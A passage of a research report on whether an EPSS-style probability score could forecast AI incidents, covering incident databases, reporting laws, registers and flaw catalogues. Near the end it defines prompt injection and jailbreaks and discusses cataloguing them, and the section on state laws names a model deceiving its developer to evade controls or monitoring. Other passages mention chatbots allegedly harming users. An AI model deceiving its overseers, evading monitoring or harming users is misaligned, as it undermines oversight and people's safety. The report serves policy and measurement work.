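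Nucleus Security argues that EPSS reacts to news of attacks instead of anticipating them. Among 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026, the median score movement was 121 times larger after listing than before. The ratio is large partly because scores moved so little before listing. If the median change before listing was 0.1 percentage points, for example, the change afterwards was about 12 points. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the other evidence that many scores rise late.

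### When the sensors are also the judge

CERT/CC objected in 2022 that "exploited in the wild" was a misleading description of what EPSS predicts. In version 2, the phrase meant that an exploitation attempt had triggered a detection signature on a network whose owner shared data with AlienVault or Fortinet. CERT/CC guessed that these owners were mostly midsize, English-speaking businesses in North America with ordinary office systems. It warned that for organisations with very different networks, the sensors' coverage of relevant attacks could be worse than random.

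It also found that EPSS fairly consistently gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices. The developers have since added more data partners and detections on individual computers, which should help. But their headline results cover the whole CVE list, so a hospital or factory can't tell from them how accurate the scores are for its own equipment.

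The developers' tests can't reveal this kind of bias, because the training and test records come from the same sensors. If no sensor can detect attacks on a flaw, a low score for it always counts as correct.

CERT/CC estimated that only about 10% of CVEs had a signature, which suggests how large the effect could be. If all the recorded attacks fell on that 10%, about 40% of the flaws with signatures would have activity in a given month. A forecaster who knew only which flaws had signatures, and gave those a 40% chance and the others zero, would have a Brier skill of about 38%. Some of version 3's 58% could therefore come from learning which flaws security companies write signatures for. That would still be partly useful, since companies presumably write signatures for flaws they expect attackers to use. The 10% estimate is older than version 3, however.

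Outsiders can't settle the matter, because without the private attack records they can't repeat the developers' test or redraw the calibration plot.

### Scores that move

A new version of EPSS can immediately change a company's workload. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post on effort and coverage, compares versions 3 and 4 using scores from 1 February 2025. The same cut-off generally selected a different number of flaws in each version, although the numbers matched at a probability of about 2.5%. Empirical Security thinks the difference came mainly from the addition of malware records.

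A company can keep its workload steady by patching a set share of its flaws, such as the 5% with the highest scores, instead of every flaw above a set probability. But if it uses the probabilities to calculate expected losses, it has to redo the calculation with each new version of the scoring model.

Scores are steadier between releases. Hellsten and colleagues cite a study by Tan and colleagues in which an average of 677 out of about 270,000 EPSS scores changed each day. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 group, 13.5% of the EPSS selection changed between day 7 and day 30, compared with 24.6% of the CVSS selection. New flaws often get their first severity score, or a replacement from another provider, during those weeks, which makes CVSS less stable than it is supposed to be.

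### Attacks that come before the forecast

EPSS can't help with a flaw that attackers use before it has a CVE entry. CERT/CC notes that when such a flaw does get an entry, it is usually because people already know about the attacks.

Martinuz and Ceravolo's figures show that CISA often lists a flaw before a forecast could be of much use. Attacks must have begun even earlier. In their 2025 group, CISA listed 132 flaws within 210 days of publication, 70 of them by day 7. In the early 2026 group, 27 of the 44 listings came by day 7. Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) finds that CISA takes about nine days to list newer flaws.

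EPSS can still help with flaws that CISA lists slightly later. Of the 22 flaws in the 2025 group that CISA listed between days 8 and 30, EPSS and CVSS each caught 10 using scores from day 7. In early 2026, EPSS caught four of six and CVSS caught two.

AI could make the forecasts less accurate in two ways. One is by adding flaws faster than attackers use them. Martinuz and Ceravolo counted 16,255 new CVEs in the first quarter of 2026, or about 5,400 a month. For the year's total to pass 100,000 by mid-November, the monthly average after March must have been about twice that. The developers trained version 5 before most of that increase. If the number of flaws with a certain set of features doubles and the number of attacks on them stays the same, a score of 10% should fall to 5%, but the model will keep giving 10% until the developers retrain it.

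AI could also weaken the clues that EPSS relies on. Public exploit code was the most influential group of features in version 3. If attackers can use AI to write their own exploits quickly, the absence of public code becomes weaker evidence that a flaw won't be attacked. Public code also becomes a less reliable sign of attacks if researchers use AI to publish working exploits for thousands of flaws that nobody attacks. *FORGE* points out that EPSS checks whether exploit code exists but not whether it works. Testing the code automatically could recover some of the lost information.

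These effects are plausible, but Martinuz and Ceravolo's results can't confirm them. Only 11 flaws in their 2026 group were later listed, and the group's scores come from version 4. Repeating their test with version 5 scores for three months of new flaws would take until early 2027, because each flaw's score takes 30 days and checking whether CISA lists the flaw takes another 180.

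## What do AI incident databases record?

Public records of harm from AI mostly start with a news story, which an editor or a language model turns into a database entry, whereas the attack records behind EPSS come from sensors. Three collections try to cover every kind of AI harm: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository.

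### From news story to database entry

AIID opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, through its website. An editor attaches the report to the existing entry on the same event or, if there is none, creates a new incident with a short description, a date, and the names of the system, its developer, its deployer and the people harmed. Following the guide by Atherton and McGregor, editors leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

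The database grew from 547 incidents in September 2023 (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*) to 962 by March 2025 (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). A year later it held 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*).

The editors number incidents in the order they add them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, ending with Incident 1618. Atherton's (2025) roundup for August to October 2025 starts at Incident 1153, so the editors added 466 incidents in a year.

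Many of these additions describe old events. Of the first 122 in the latest batch, only 41 have incident dates in May, June or July 2026. One of the others describes a wrongful arrest from 2021.

The OECD monitor has no editors choosing individual stories. OECD describes an automated process that has run daily since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI.
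2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.
3. The same models classify each article separately, and the event gets whichever label is most common among its articles.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked news outlets.
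5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini assesses whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD gives two figures for how many entries this process produces, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. Its website showed about 17,100 incidents and hazards in August 2026. At 30 a day, the process would have added about 19,000 since November 2024, more than the total on the website, so 30 can't have been the average. It could be the recent rate or the number before merging.

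AIAAIC began in June 2019 and, like AIID, relies on editors and public submissions of media reports. Its editors assess each report's relevance, impact, credibility and volume, then classify and summarise it and publish the result in an online spreadsheet. According to Dixon and Frase, the repository had over 1,100 entries in July 2023. It also includes controversies and covers algorithms and automation that may not count as AI, so its total doesn't measure the same thing as AIID's.

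The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label AIID's entries and doesn't collect incidents itself, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The labels cover the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU AI Act, the cause, and the kind of risk, which is classified into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Users can then count, for example, severe incidents involving discrimination without reading every report.

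### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was still no common definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A count can include or exclude whole groups of events depending on the definition used.

AIID includes near harm, but only when something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is an incident, but if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, that usually isn't, because the safeguard worked. Under the OECD's definitions, both events would probably be hazards.

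The following table applies the two sets of rules to a few events. The OECD labels are inferred from the OECD's definitions, except in the fourth row, which is a real entry.

| Event | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A robot injures a worker | Incident | Incident |
| A worker cuts the power before a robot injures anyone | Incident | Hazard |
| Researchers show that an attack on a type of model is possible in theory | Issue | Hazard, if the news covers it |
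| Someone signs a contract for AI mine detection, with no harm or malfunction | At most an issue | Hazard |
| A lawyer finds invented citations in a private draft | Usually not an incident | Unlikely to reach the news |

The OECD site listed the mine-detection contract as a hazard because the system might malfunction or be misused. A count that combines hazards and incidents therefore includes some events in which nothing had gone wrong.

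AIID is also stricter than EPSS about failed attacks. EPSS counts any logged attempt to exploit a flaw, while AIID counts an attempt to exploit an AI system as near harm only if it had a real target and a credible path to harm.

AIID records allegations, so it can list a lawsuit's claim that a chatbot contributed to a death as an incident before any court has ruled. Editors use words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" in the title, and may later reclassify or remove the entry if the evidence that AI was involved is discredited. The OECD doesn't verify the news stories it uses either. A forecasting model trained on one of these databases would therefore predict public claims of harm, some of which will turn out to be wrong.

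Each entry adds one to the total, but entries differ in scale, most of all when similar events repeat. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Incidents 1477 and 1478 each cover one Florida household that scammers targeted with an AI-generated picture of its missing dog.

Some events have no obvious boundaries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm began to affect decisions, and the harm continued long afterwards, as some children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

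### Incidents, issues and variants

AIID's editors once had to reject reports of dangerous systems that hadn't yet harmed anyone. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second category, the issue, for harm that hasn't happened yet or hasn't been detected. The idea came from the CVE list. An issue is more like a CVE than an incident is, since an incident is closer to an attack.

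The proposal's example is facial recognition at Israeli military checkpoints. AIID had received at least nine reports about the systems but knew of no case where one had misidentified a Palestinian. Under the proposal, the reports would be classified as issues until somebody documented a misidentification, which would be an incident. An editor could instead have argued that the surveillance itself violated people's rights and was already an incident.

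If the system then misidentified a hundred more people, writing up each case separately would overwhelm the editors. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed recording such cases as variants, which are separate events that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Each variant takes the original incident's number followed by a second number, so the fourth variant of Incident 50 would be 50.4.

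Variants could in principle help with forecasting by showing how often a known failure recurs. But the editors have discretion over when to use them. They can create a full incident instead if grouping the events would hide differences in place, people or institutional response. They also avoid the variant label when nobody knows which system was involved, which is common with deepfakes.

A coordinated campaign and the notable events within it can each have their own entries, so adding up all the entries can count some harm twice.

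### One accident under two sets of rules

In AIID's second incident, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the entry with two of its reports. According to the incident description, 24 workers went to hospital. One report's headline gives the same figure, while the other's gives one worker in critical condition and 54 treated. Both can be right, since not everyone who needs treatment goes to hospital. But a person or model rating severity from a single headline could rate it differently depending on which headline they used.

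If the accident happened today, the OECD monitor would pick it up only if Event Registry tagged the coverage as being about AI. It might not, because one of the two reports attributes the accident to "an automated machine". Once tagged, the accident would probably count as an incident, since it injured people. The injury figure in the summary would depend on which three articles o3-mini received.

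The records would diverge further if a regulator published its findings months later. AIID's editors would add the findings to the existing incident. The OECD process adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. The accident would then have two entries unless the similarity check caught the match.

The databases also differ in how many incidents they contain on a single subject. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both in August 2024 for incidents affecting workers. The OECD monitor had 600 for the United States alone since January 2023, while AIID had 57 across all countries and years.

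Part of the gap comes from hazards, since the monitor marked 35% of its entries as future threats. Without those, it still has about 390 entries, nearly seven times AIID's total. Ledford also checked the AIID entries by hand and excluded many that matched a keyword but had little to do with work, whereas the OECD figure relies on an automatic label. The search predates the monitor's switch to language models, so the ratio may have changed since. Even so, the two sources would give very different estimates of how often AI harms workers.

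### How good are the data?

Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all AIID entries have the basic facts, such as a title, a date and the parties involved, but the dates aren't always exact. Editors use the date of the event if they can find it, or else the date harm first occurred. If they can't find either, they may use the date of a lawsuit or news article. Three of the first 122 entries in the latest batch have no date in their listing. Of the other 119, 14 are dated the first of a month, when chance would produce about four, so editors probably chose several of those dates because they knew only the month or year. A forecast with a 30-day window could put such an event in the wrong period.

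Coverage depends heavily on where the editors look. Atherton and McGregor expect English-language stories, wealthy countries, famous companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented. The editors' efforts to correct this also affect the numbers. In early 2026, Atherton searched Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed. Reports of election deepfakes then led Atherton to look through local coverage in Kosovo. At least 15 of the 148 additions from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

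A few people also submit many of the reports. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent AIID only one, while a handful had sent hundreds each. The most active were current or former editors. If one of them left or changed interests, the number and type of new entries could change even if AI systems caused as much harm as before.

Companies have added little information. AIID invites developers and deployers to respond to incidents, hoping to learn what went wrong. Richards and colleagues examined 163 reports that editors had marked as responses and found that only five met AIID's basic definition of one. None seemed to have come directly from the company involved. Most entries therefore lack technical details such as the model version, which matters because a product can change a great deal while keeping the same name.

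Far fewer incidents have detailed labels than have basic facts recorded. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, including one for types of harm from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and one for technical causes, called Goals, Methods and Failures. When the database had over 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues reported that 214 had CSET labels and 188 had Goals, Methods and Failures labels. An early set of CSET labels on the database's website covers 100 incidents. The annotators recorded harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and marked the other 44 as unclear or unknown.

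The MIT tracker's automatic labels fill many of these gaps, but even people find the judgements behind them hard. MIT asked two reviewers to classify 10 incidents independently and measured their agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the EU risk level.

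The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on one set of answers, which MIT used to test eight language models. On severity, several models matched these answers at least as well as the reviewers had originally matched each other. On the EU risk level, four of the eight did worse than chance. After MIT clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications.

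This is encouraging, but MIT wrote the clarifications using the same 10 incidents, so they may work less well on new ones. MIT plans a larger test with incidents held back for checking. The comparison also unduly favours the models, because the settled answers combine both reviewers' judgements. Each reviewer probably agreed with those answers more closely than with the other reviewer, so a model could pass MIT's test and still be less reliable than either of them.

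The OECD's published method includes no error rate for its classifications. The OECD is reprocessing entries from before November 2024 with the new method, and until it finishes, any apparent trend across that date could be due to the change in software. AIID offers dated copies of its whole database, as CISA does for its catalogue, so researchers can check an old forecast against what the database contained at the time.

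### What companies must report by law

News coverage will always miss incidents that only the company knows about. Several laws now require companies to report some of these incidents to governments. Sidhu and colleagues compare the laws' definitions and most of their reporting deadlines. None of these laws defines the term "AI incident", and each covers a narrower group of events.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
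|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
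| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

Under the EU law, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Near misses don't count. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and policing, so reports under Article 73 could eventually include cases of discrimination that journalists never hear about.

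Those reports are not required yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but only to the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

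California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue over $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves.
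- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can qualify before anyone is hurt. The definition would exclude most of AIID's usual entries, such as deepfake scams, false citations in court filings and robotaxi crashes. The two state laws may reveal rare events that news databases miss, but they will probably produce too few reports to train a statistical model.

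Much of what companies report will also stay private. None of the four schemes requires governments to publish individual reports. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents, but with anonymised and combined data. Forecasters could use it to check forecasts of the number of incidents in a year, but not separate forecasts for each system, because it wouldn't identify the developers or models involved.

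The European reports would be more useful to researchers if regulators shared them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft template has fields for the product's EU database number, serial or batch number, and software version. It also has fields for when the incident started, when it ended and when the company detected it. News stories rarely include all of this. But the template doesn't define the end date, so one company might give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

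The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, lists 29 criteria for describing an incident. Governments and companies can adopt it voluntarily. The criteria include how the system was being used, how much autonomy it had, who was harmed, and whether AI was the direct cause or only contributed. If national regulators used the same criteria, researchers could combine their records without reclassifying every case.

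The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents to its monitor using this framework, and also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Submissions could cover events that never made the news, and describe them better than a model can from three articles. But someone would still have to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system and choose to report it.

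## Which inputs of an exploitation score are missing for AI?

An AI version of EPSS would need the same kinds of data about AI systems that EPSS has about software flaws. Some of that data exists, mostly inside AI companies. The biggest missing piece is a list of systems with no recorded harm.

| Input | What EPSS uses | Closest thing for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of everything at risk | The CVE list | Registers of medical devices and EU high-risk systems; sites that host open models | No list covers most AI systems in use |
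| Stable identifiers | CVE numbers | Incident numbers, product names, model names | A company can change a hosted model and keep its name |
| Dated outcomes | Days on which sensors logged attacks | Incident dates, mostly from news stories | Many dates are approximate |
| Automatic sensors | Intrusion detectors and honeypots | AI companies' monitoring software | The logs are private |
| Features known before the event | Dated facts about every CVE | Model documentation, test results, release dates | Few describe the product that people use |
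| Fixed window | 30 days | Any period a forecaster chooses | Too few well-dated events to check short forecasts |
| Body that pools private data | FIRST and its data partners | MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Relies on voluntary reports |

AI companies have something like sensors. Sidhu and colleagues describe software that screens what users type and what the model answers, slower programs that review flagged conversations, and programs that periodically search stored logs. These could record attempted misuse every day, much as EPSS's sensors record attacks. But they can't follow a deepfake or a piece of bad advice after it leaves the company's servers. They also miss some failures in the company's own services. In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest.

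Getting companies to share these logs would be harder than it was for EPSS. A security company's logs show what attackers do to other companies' software, while an AI company's logs would show its own product failing and could become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor (2026), who heads the organisation behind AIID, says in the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that companies need accident records to improve their products, but that product liability makes those records politically difficult to collect. The talk also describes working together on security as commercially simpler for companies.

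MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list, also runs the closest thing to a body that pools AI incident data, its AI Incident Sharing scheme. Anyone can submit an incident, and a group of trusted contributors receives anonymised data. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) compares the scheme to its work on CVE. Anonymity should encourage companies to report, but a forecaster who doesn't know which system failed can't look up what was known about it beforehand. MITRE could solve this by keeping the names private and publishing only scores, as the EPSS developers do with their partners' records.

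Incident databases also record outcomes less clearly than a sensor log does. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC. Where a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they treated the decision as wrong. That is reasonable for mapping the kinds of harm AI can cause, but a forecaster who used the same labels would count possible harms as actual ones. Li and colleagues also note that both databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking, rarely appear.

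Predictive features are hard to get from AI incident databases because most entries describe a system only after something has gone wrong. A model trained on those descriptions could learn to predict harm from the word "lawsuit", which wouldn't help with forecasting because the word usually appears after the harm has occurred.

### Nothing to compare the incidents with

EPSS learns by comparing exploited CVEs with the rest of the CVE list. An AI incident database contains only incidents, the equivalent of the exploited CVEs, so a classifier trained on it alone could get every case right by always predicting "incident".

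Suppose that 60 of 100 recorded incidents involve chatbots, and that each incident involves a different system. If chatbots make up 30% of the AI systems in use, a chatbot is 3.5 times as likely as another system to have a recorded incident. If they make up 90%, a chatbot is one-sixth as likely, even though the incident records are the same.

Li and colleagues found that most of the 499 incidents arose from how people used the system, often maliciously, and that most harmed someone other than the user. They warn that their data probably don't represent how often each harm happens. Because these findings are shares of reported incidents, they can't show which generative AI systems are more likely than others to cause harm.

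AIID's issues and the OECD's hazards cover events without recorded harm, but only events that somebody thought looked dangerous. Comparing them with incidents might show which reported dangers go on to cause harm, but it wouldn't show how either group differs from the many systems that nobody has written about.

### What should get the probability?

Before anyone can list the missing cases, they have to decide what counts as one case. There are at least four options.

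| Forecast unit | Example | Where a list could come from | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | A prompt that gets round a model's safety training | AI flaw databases | The same prompt may work on many models, and incident reports rarely identify the flaw |
| Model version | One release of a language model | Release notes and model hubs | Hosted models can change without a new name, and one version can run inside thousands of products |
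| Deployed system | One hospital's triage software | Official registers | Most systems are in no register, and the owner can replace the model inside |
| System, use and harm | A robotaxi service injuring a cyclist | A grid of systems, uses and types of harm | Nearly all the combinations have no recorded events |

Outsiders often can't tell model versions apart, though these seem like the natural equivalent of software versions. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that companies offer most consumer models as online services, where users can't see the version. Once the company fixes a problem, nobody outside can reproduce it.

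An AI model's version isn't always enough to identify what failed. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about reporting AI flaws. Developers said that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or other companies' products. Most of the 12 reporting systems the researchers compared collect only the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

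A forecast could treat the service as the unit and the model version as a feature. For example, it could cover a named chatbot service for all of March, whatever model is running behind it. EPSS already works like this, since a CVE keeps its number while the facts about it change. A major mid-month update could make the forecast less accurate, but it would still be clear which incidents counted.

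A model version is also a poor unit for forecasting if the event is too broad. The most popular models probably contribute to some harm every month, while most others have hardly any users, so a forecast of "any incident" would mainly identify the popular models.

Dividing the cases more finely solves that problem but leaves very few events per case. Combining 500 systems, 20 uses and 10 types of harm would give 100,000 cases. AIID has recently grown by about 39 incidents a month. Even if every incident had happened in the month it was added and belonged to a different case, the monthly base rate would be only 0.04%. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so the cases would need constant revision.

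A deployed system with a defined use is probably the best compromise. Someone is responsible for it, a register can list it, and its owner can act on the forecast. Identifying it reliably would still take work. Even in ordinary software, inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect flaws to affected products, as the CVE Program (2026) heard at a forum in July 2026. McGregor and colleagues proposed a numbering scheme for AI incidents that several databases could share, because each number includes a prefix for the database that issued it. But the scheme identifies incidents, and a forecaster also needs an identifier for the system.

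### Registers that include harmless systems

The EU AI Act provides for a public database in which companies must register most kinds of high-risk system before putting them on the market. The European Commission's draft incident report has a field for the system's number in this database, so a researcher with access to the reports could match incidents to registered systems.

The database has large gaps, however. Systems for policing, migration and border control go in a section the public can't see. A single entry can cover a recruitment tool that thousands of employers use in different ways. Because the Act's high-risk duties were postponed, the database is also unlikely to be much use to forecasters before December 2027.

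The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. Each of the list's more than a thousand entries gives the maker, the date of the decision and a submission number. The FDA also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, so a forecaster could check which listed devices have such reports. The list doesn't show how many hospitals use each device, and some devices may have no users.

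Model hubs such as Hugging Face host millions of models that anyone can download. They keep a dated history of changes to each model's files, which hosted services lack. But the best-known AI products run on models that their developers don't release, so hubs leave out many of the systems that appear in incident reports. If a researcher compared incidents involving commercial chatbots with models chosen at random from a hub, a classifier could do well just by learning to recognise commercial chatbots.

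Any such register must include systems before anyone knows which of them will cause harm. If officials added a system only after an incident drew their attention to it, registered systems would look more dangerous than they are.

### When "no record" doesn't mean "no harm"

Suppose a country has a complete register of 10,000 deployed AI systems, and 200 of them have a recorded incident during a year. The other 9,800 include both harmless systems and systems whose harms nobody reported. Statisticians call this positive and unlabelled data.

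Suppose also that 2,080 of the systems make decisions that no person reviews, and that 120 of these have a recorded incident, or 5.8%. Of the 7,920 systems with human review, 80 have one, or 1.0%. If every record is correct and the reporting probability, $c$, is the same for every system, the chance of harm for a system with features $x$ is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{record} \mid x)}{c}$$

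If the records include a quarter of the systems that cause harm, the true rates of harm are 23% for systems without human review and 4% for systems with it. The systems' ranking doesn't change, but each probability is four times the one calculated from the records.

Reporting is unlikely to be that even. Suppose the records include half of the harmful systems without human review but only a tenth of those with it. The true rates are then 11.5% without review and 10.1% with it, so almost all of the apparent, nearly sixfold difference in danger comes from uneven reporting.

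Incident records alone can't show which of these descriptions is right. Somebody would have to investigate a random sample of systems, including those with no reports, to find out how many had caused harm. EPSS avoids this problem by forecasting only recorded activity. An AI score could do the same, but its accuracy would then depend on journalists and editors continuing to notice the same kinds of harm.

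### What a small sample can recover

Even with a complete register, collecting the features of 10,000 systems would take a lot of work. Case-control sampling, which Allodi and Massacci used on software flaws, reduces that work. A researcher takes all 200 systems with a recorded incident and a random 200 of the 9,800 without one. In the example, 120 of the systems with a recorded incident have no human review, compared with about 40 of the sampled systems without one.

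Logistic regression on these 400 systems gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -0.69 + 1.79x$$

where $x$ is 1 if nobody reviews the system's decisions and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of 1.79 means that having no human review multiplies the odds of a recorded incident by 6. The same is true in the full register, because picking the systems by outcome doesn't change the odds ratio.

The probabilities are far too high, though. The equation gives 75% for systems without review and 33% for the others, because half of the sample had an incident, compared with 2% of the register. Correcting this requires changing only the intercept:

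$$\beta_0 = \beta_0^* - \ln\left[\frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}} \times \frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right]$$

Here $\beta_0^*$ is the intercept from the sample, $\bar{y}$ is the share of the sample with an incident, and $\tau$ is the base rate in the whole population. With $\bar{y} = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.02$, the term in brackets is 49, and its logarithm is 3.89. The corrected intercept is −4.58, which gives probabilities of 5.8% and 1.0%. These match the probabilities from the full register, but the researcher needed features for only 4% of the systems.

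The correction works only if the base rate is right:

| Assumed base rate | No human review | Human review | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 6 |
| 2% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 6 |
| 10% | 25% | 5.3% | 6 |

A regulator could use any row and inspect systems in the same order, but would need the correct row to get usable probabilities. Somebody has to guess how many systems are in use unless a register records the number, in which case the base rate is 200 divided by 10,000.

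The comparison systems also have to come from the same population as the systems with incidents. Allodi and Massacci could draw theirs from the NVD, but there is no similar database for AI. Case-control sampling doesn't correct for uneven reporting, so the odds ratio of 6 could mostly reflect which harms make the news.

### Attempts to list AI flaws

Another approach is to copy the CVE list more directly by cataloguing flaws in AI systems. In *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, the security company Expel counts 50 CVEs associated with Claude, all in tools that can take actions such as running commands on a user's computer. It reports an EPSS score of 30% for one that affects Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. So EPSS already forecasts attacks on some AI products, but not the harm those products might cause when nobody is attacking them.

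Estimates of the number of AI-related CVEs vary widely. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a team of AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 and found that about 2,000 (1.57%) were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these were traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on, and the rest involved attacks on AI models. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025 alone, or 4.42% of that year's total. Its categories include graphics processors as well as language-model tools, which probably explains part of the gap.

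The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) includes failures that the CVE list leaves out. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities (failures that keep recurring) and 10 reports (each describing one documented occurrence) on its website. AVID has since narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI and treats its records from before 2025 as legacy entries. It plans to release new entries every one or two weeks. Its records can include a CVSS severity score, but forecasting likelihood would also require data on when each failure had caused harm.

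Longpre and colleagues are trying to make flaws easier to report. The 12 reporting systems they compared have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three allow anonymous reports. Researchers who find a flaw affecting several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each company, and there is little evidence that developers share what they learn with competitors. FLARE-AI lets a researcher write one machine-readable report and send it to many recipients. It accepts every kind of flaw, including those that haven't caused harm, as Longpre and others proposed in 2025.

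By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports. This leaves reporters in control and avoids a single store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal, but it also means forecasters won't get a list from FLARE-AI unless the recipients publish the reports. If they do, the common format should make the reports much easier to combine.

### Can a jailbreak have a CVE?

Some AI flaws fit the CVE format well. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. A CVE entry reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. It lists the affected versions, starting with 16.0, and the versions that fixed the problem, so a company can check which version it has and install the update.

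A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. It usually has no list of affected and fixed versions. It may work on several companies' models, succeed only some of the time, and stop working after an unannounced update. The CVE definition also requires a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which a jailbreak may not cause. OpenAI can issue CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (OpenAI, 2025). The policy also generally excludes flaws on OpenAI's servers, even ordinary security flaws, so the CVE list will miss many problems in hosted AI products.

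Other companies make similar distinctions. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines AI vendors' rules for reporting flaws and finds that seven exclude attacks that result from expected model behaviour. Vendors were much more willing to accept reports of poisoned training data or of attempts to copy a model.

A biased output is harder still to catalogue, because one example proves little. Cattell and colleagues compare the problem to missed messages in a spam filter, which everyone expects to some extent. Even thousands of missed emails might require only routine retraining, but an easy way to get any message past the filter would be worth reporting. To show that a hiring model is biased, a researcher needs a representative sample of its decisions, which may be available only to the company.

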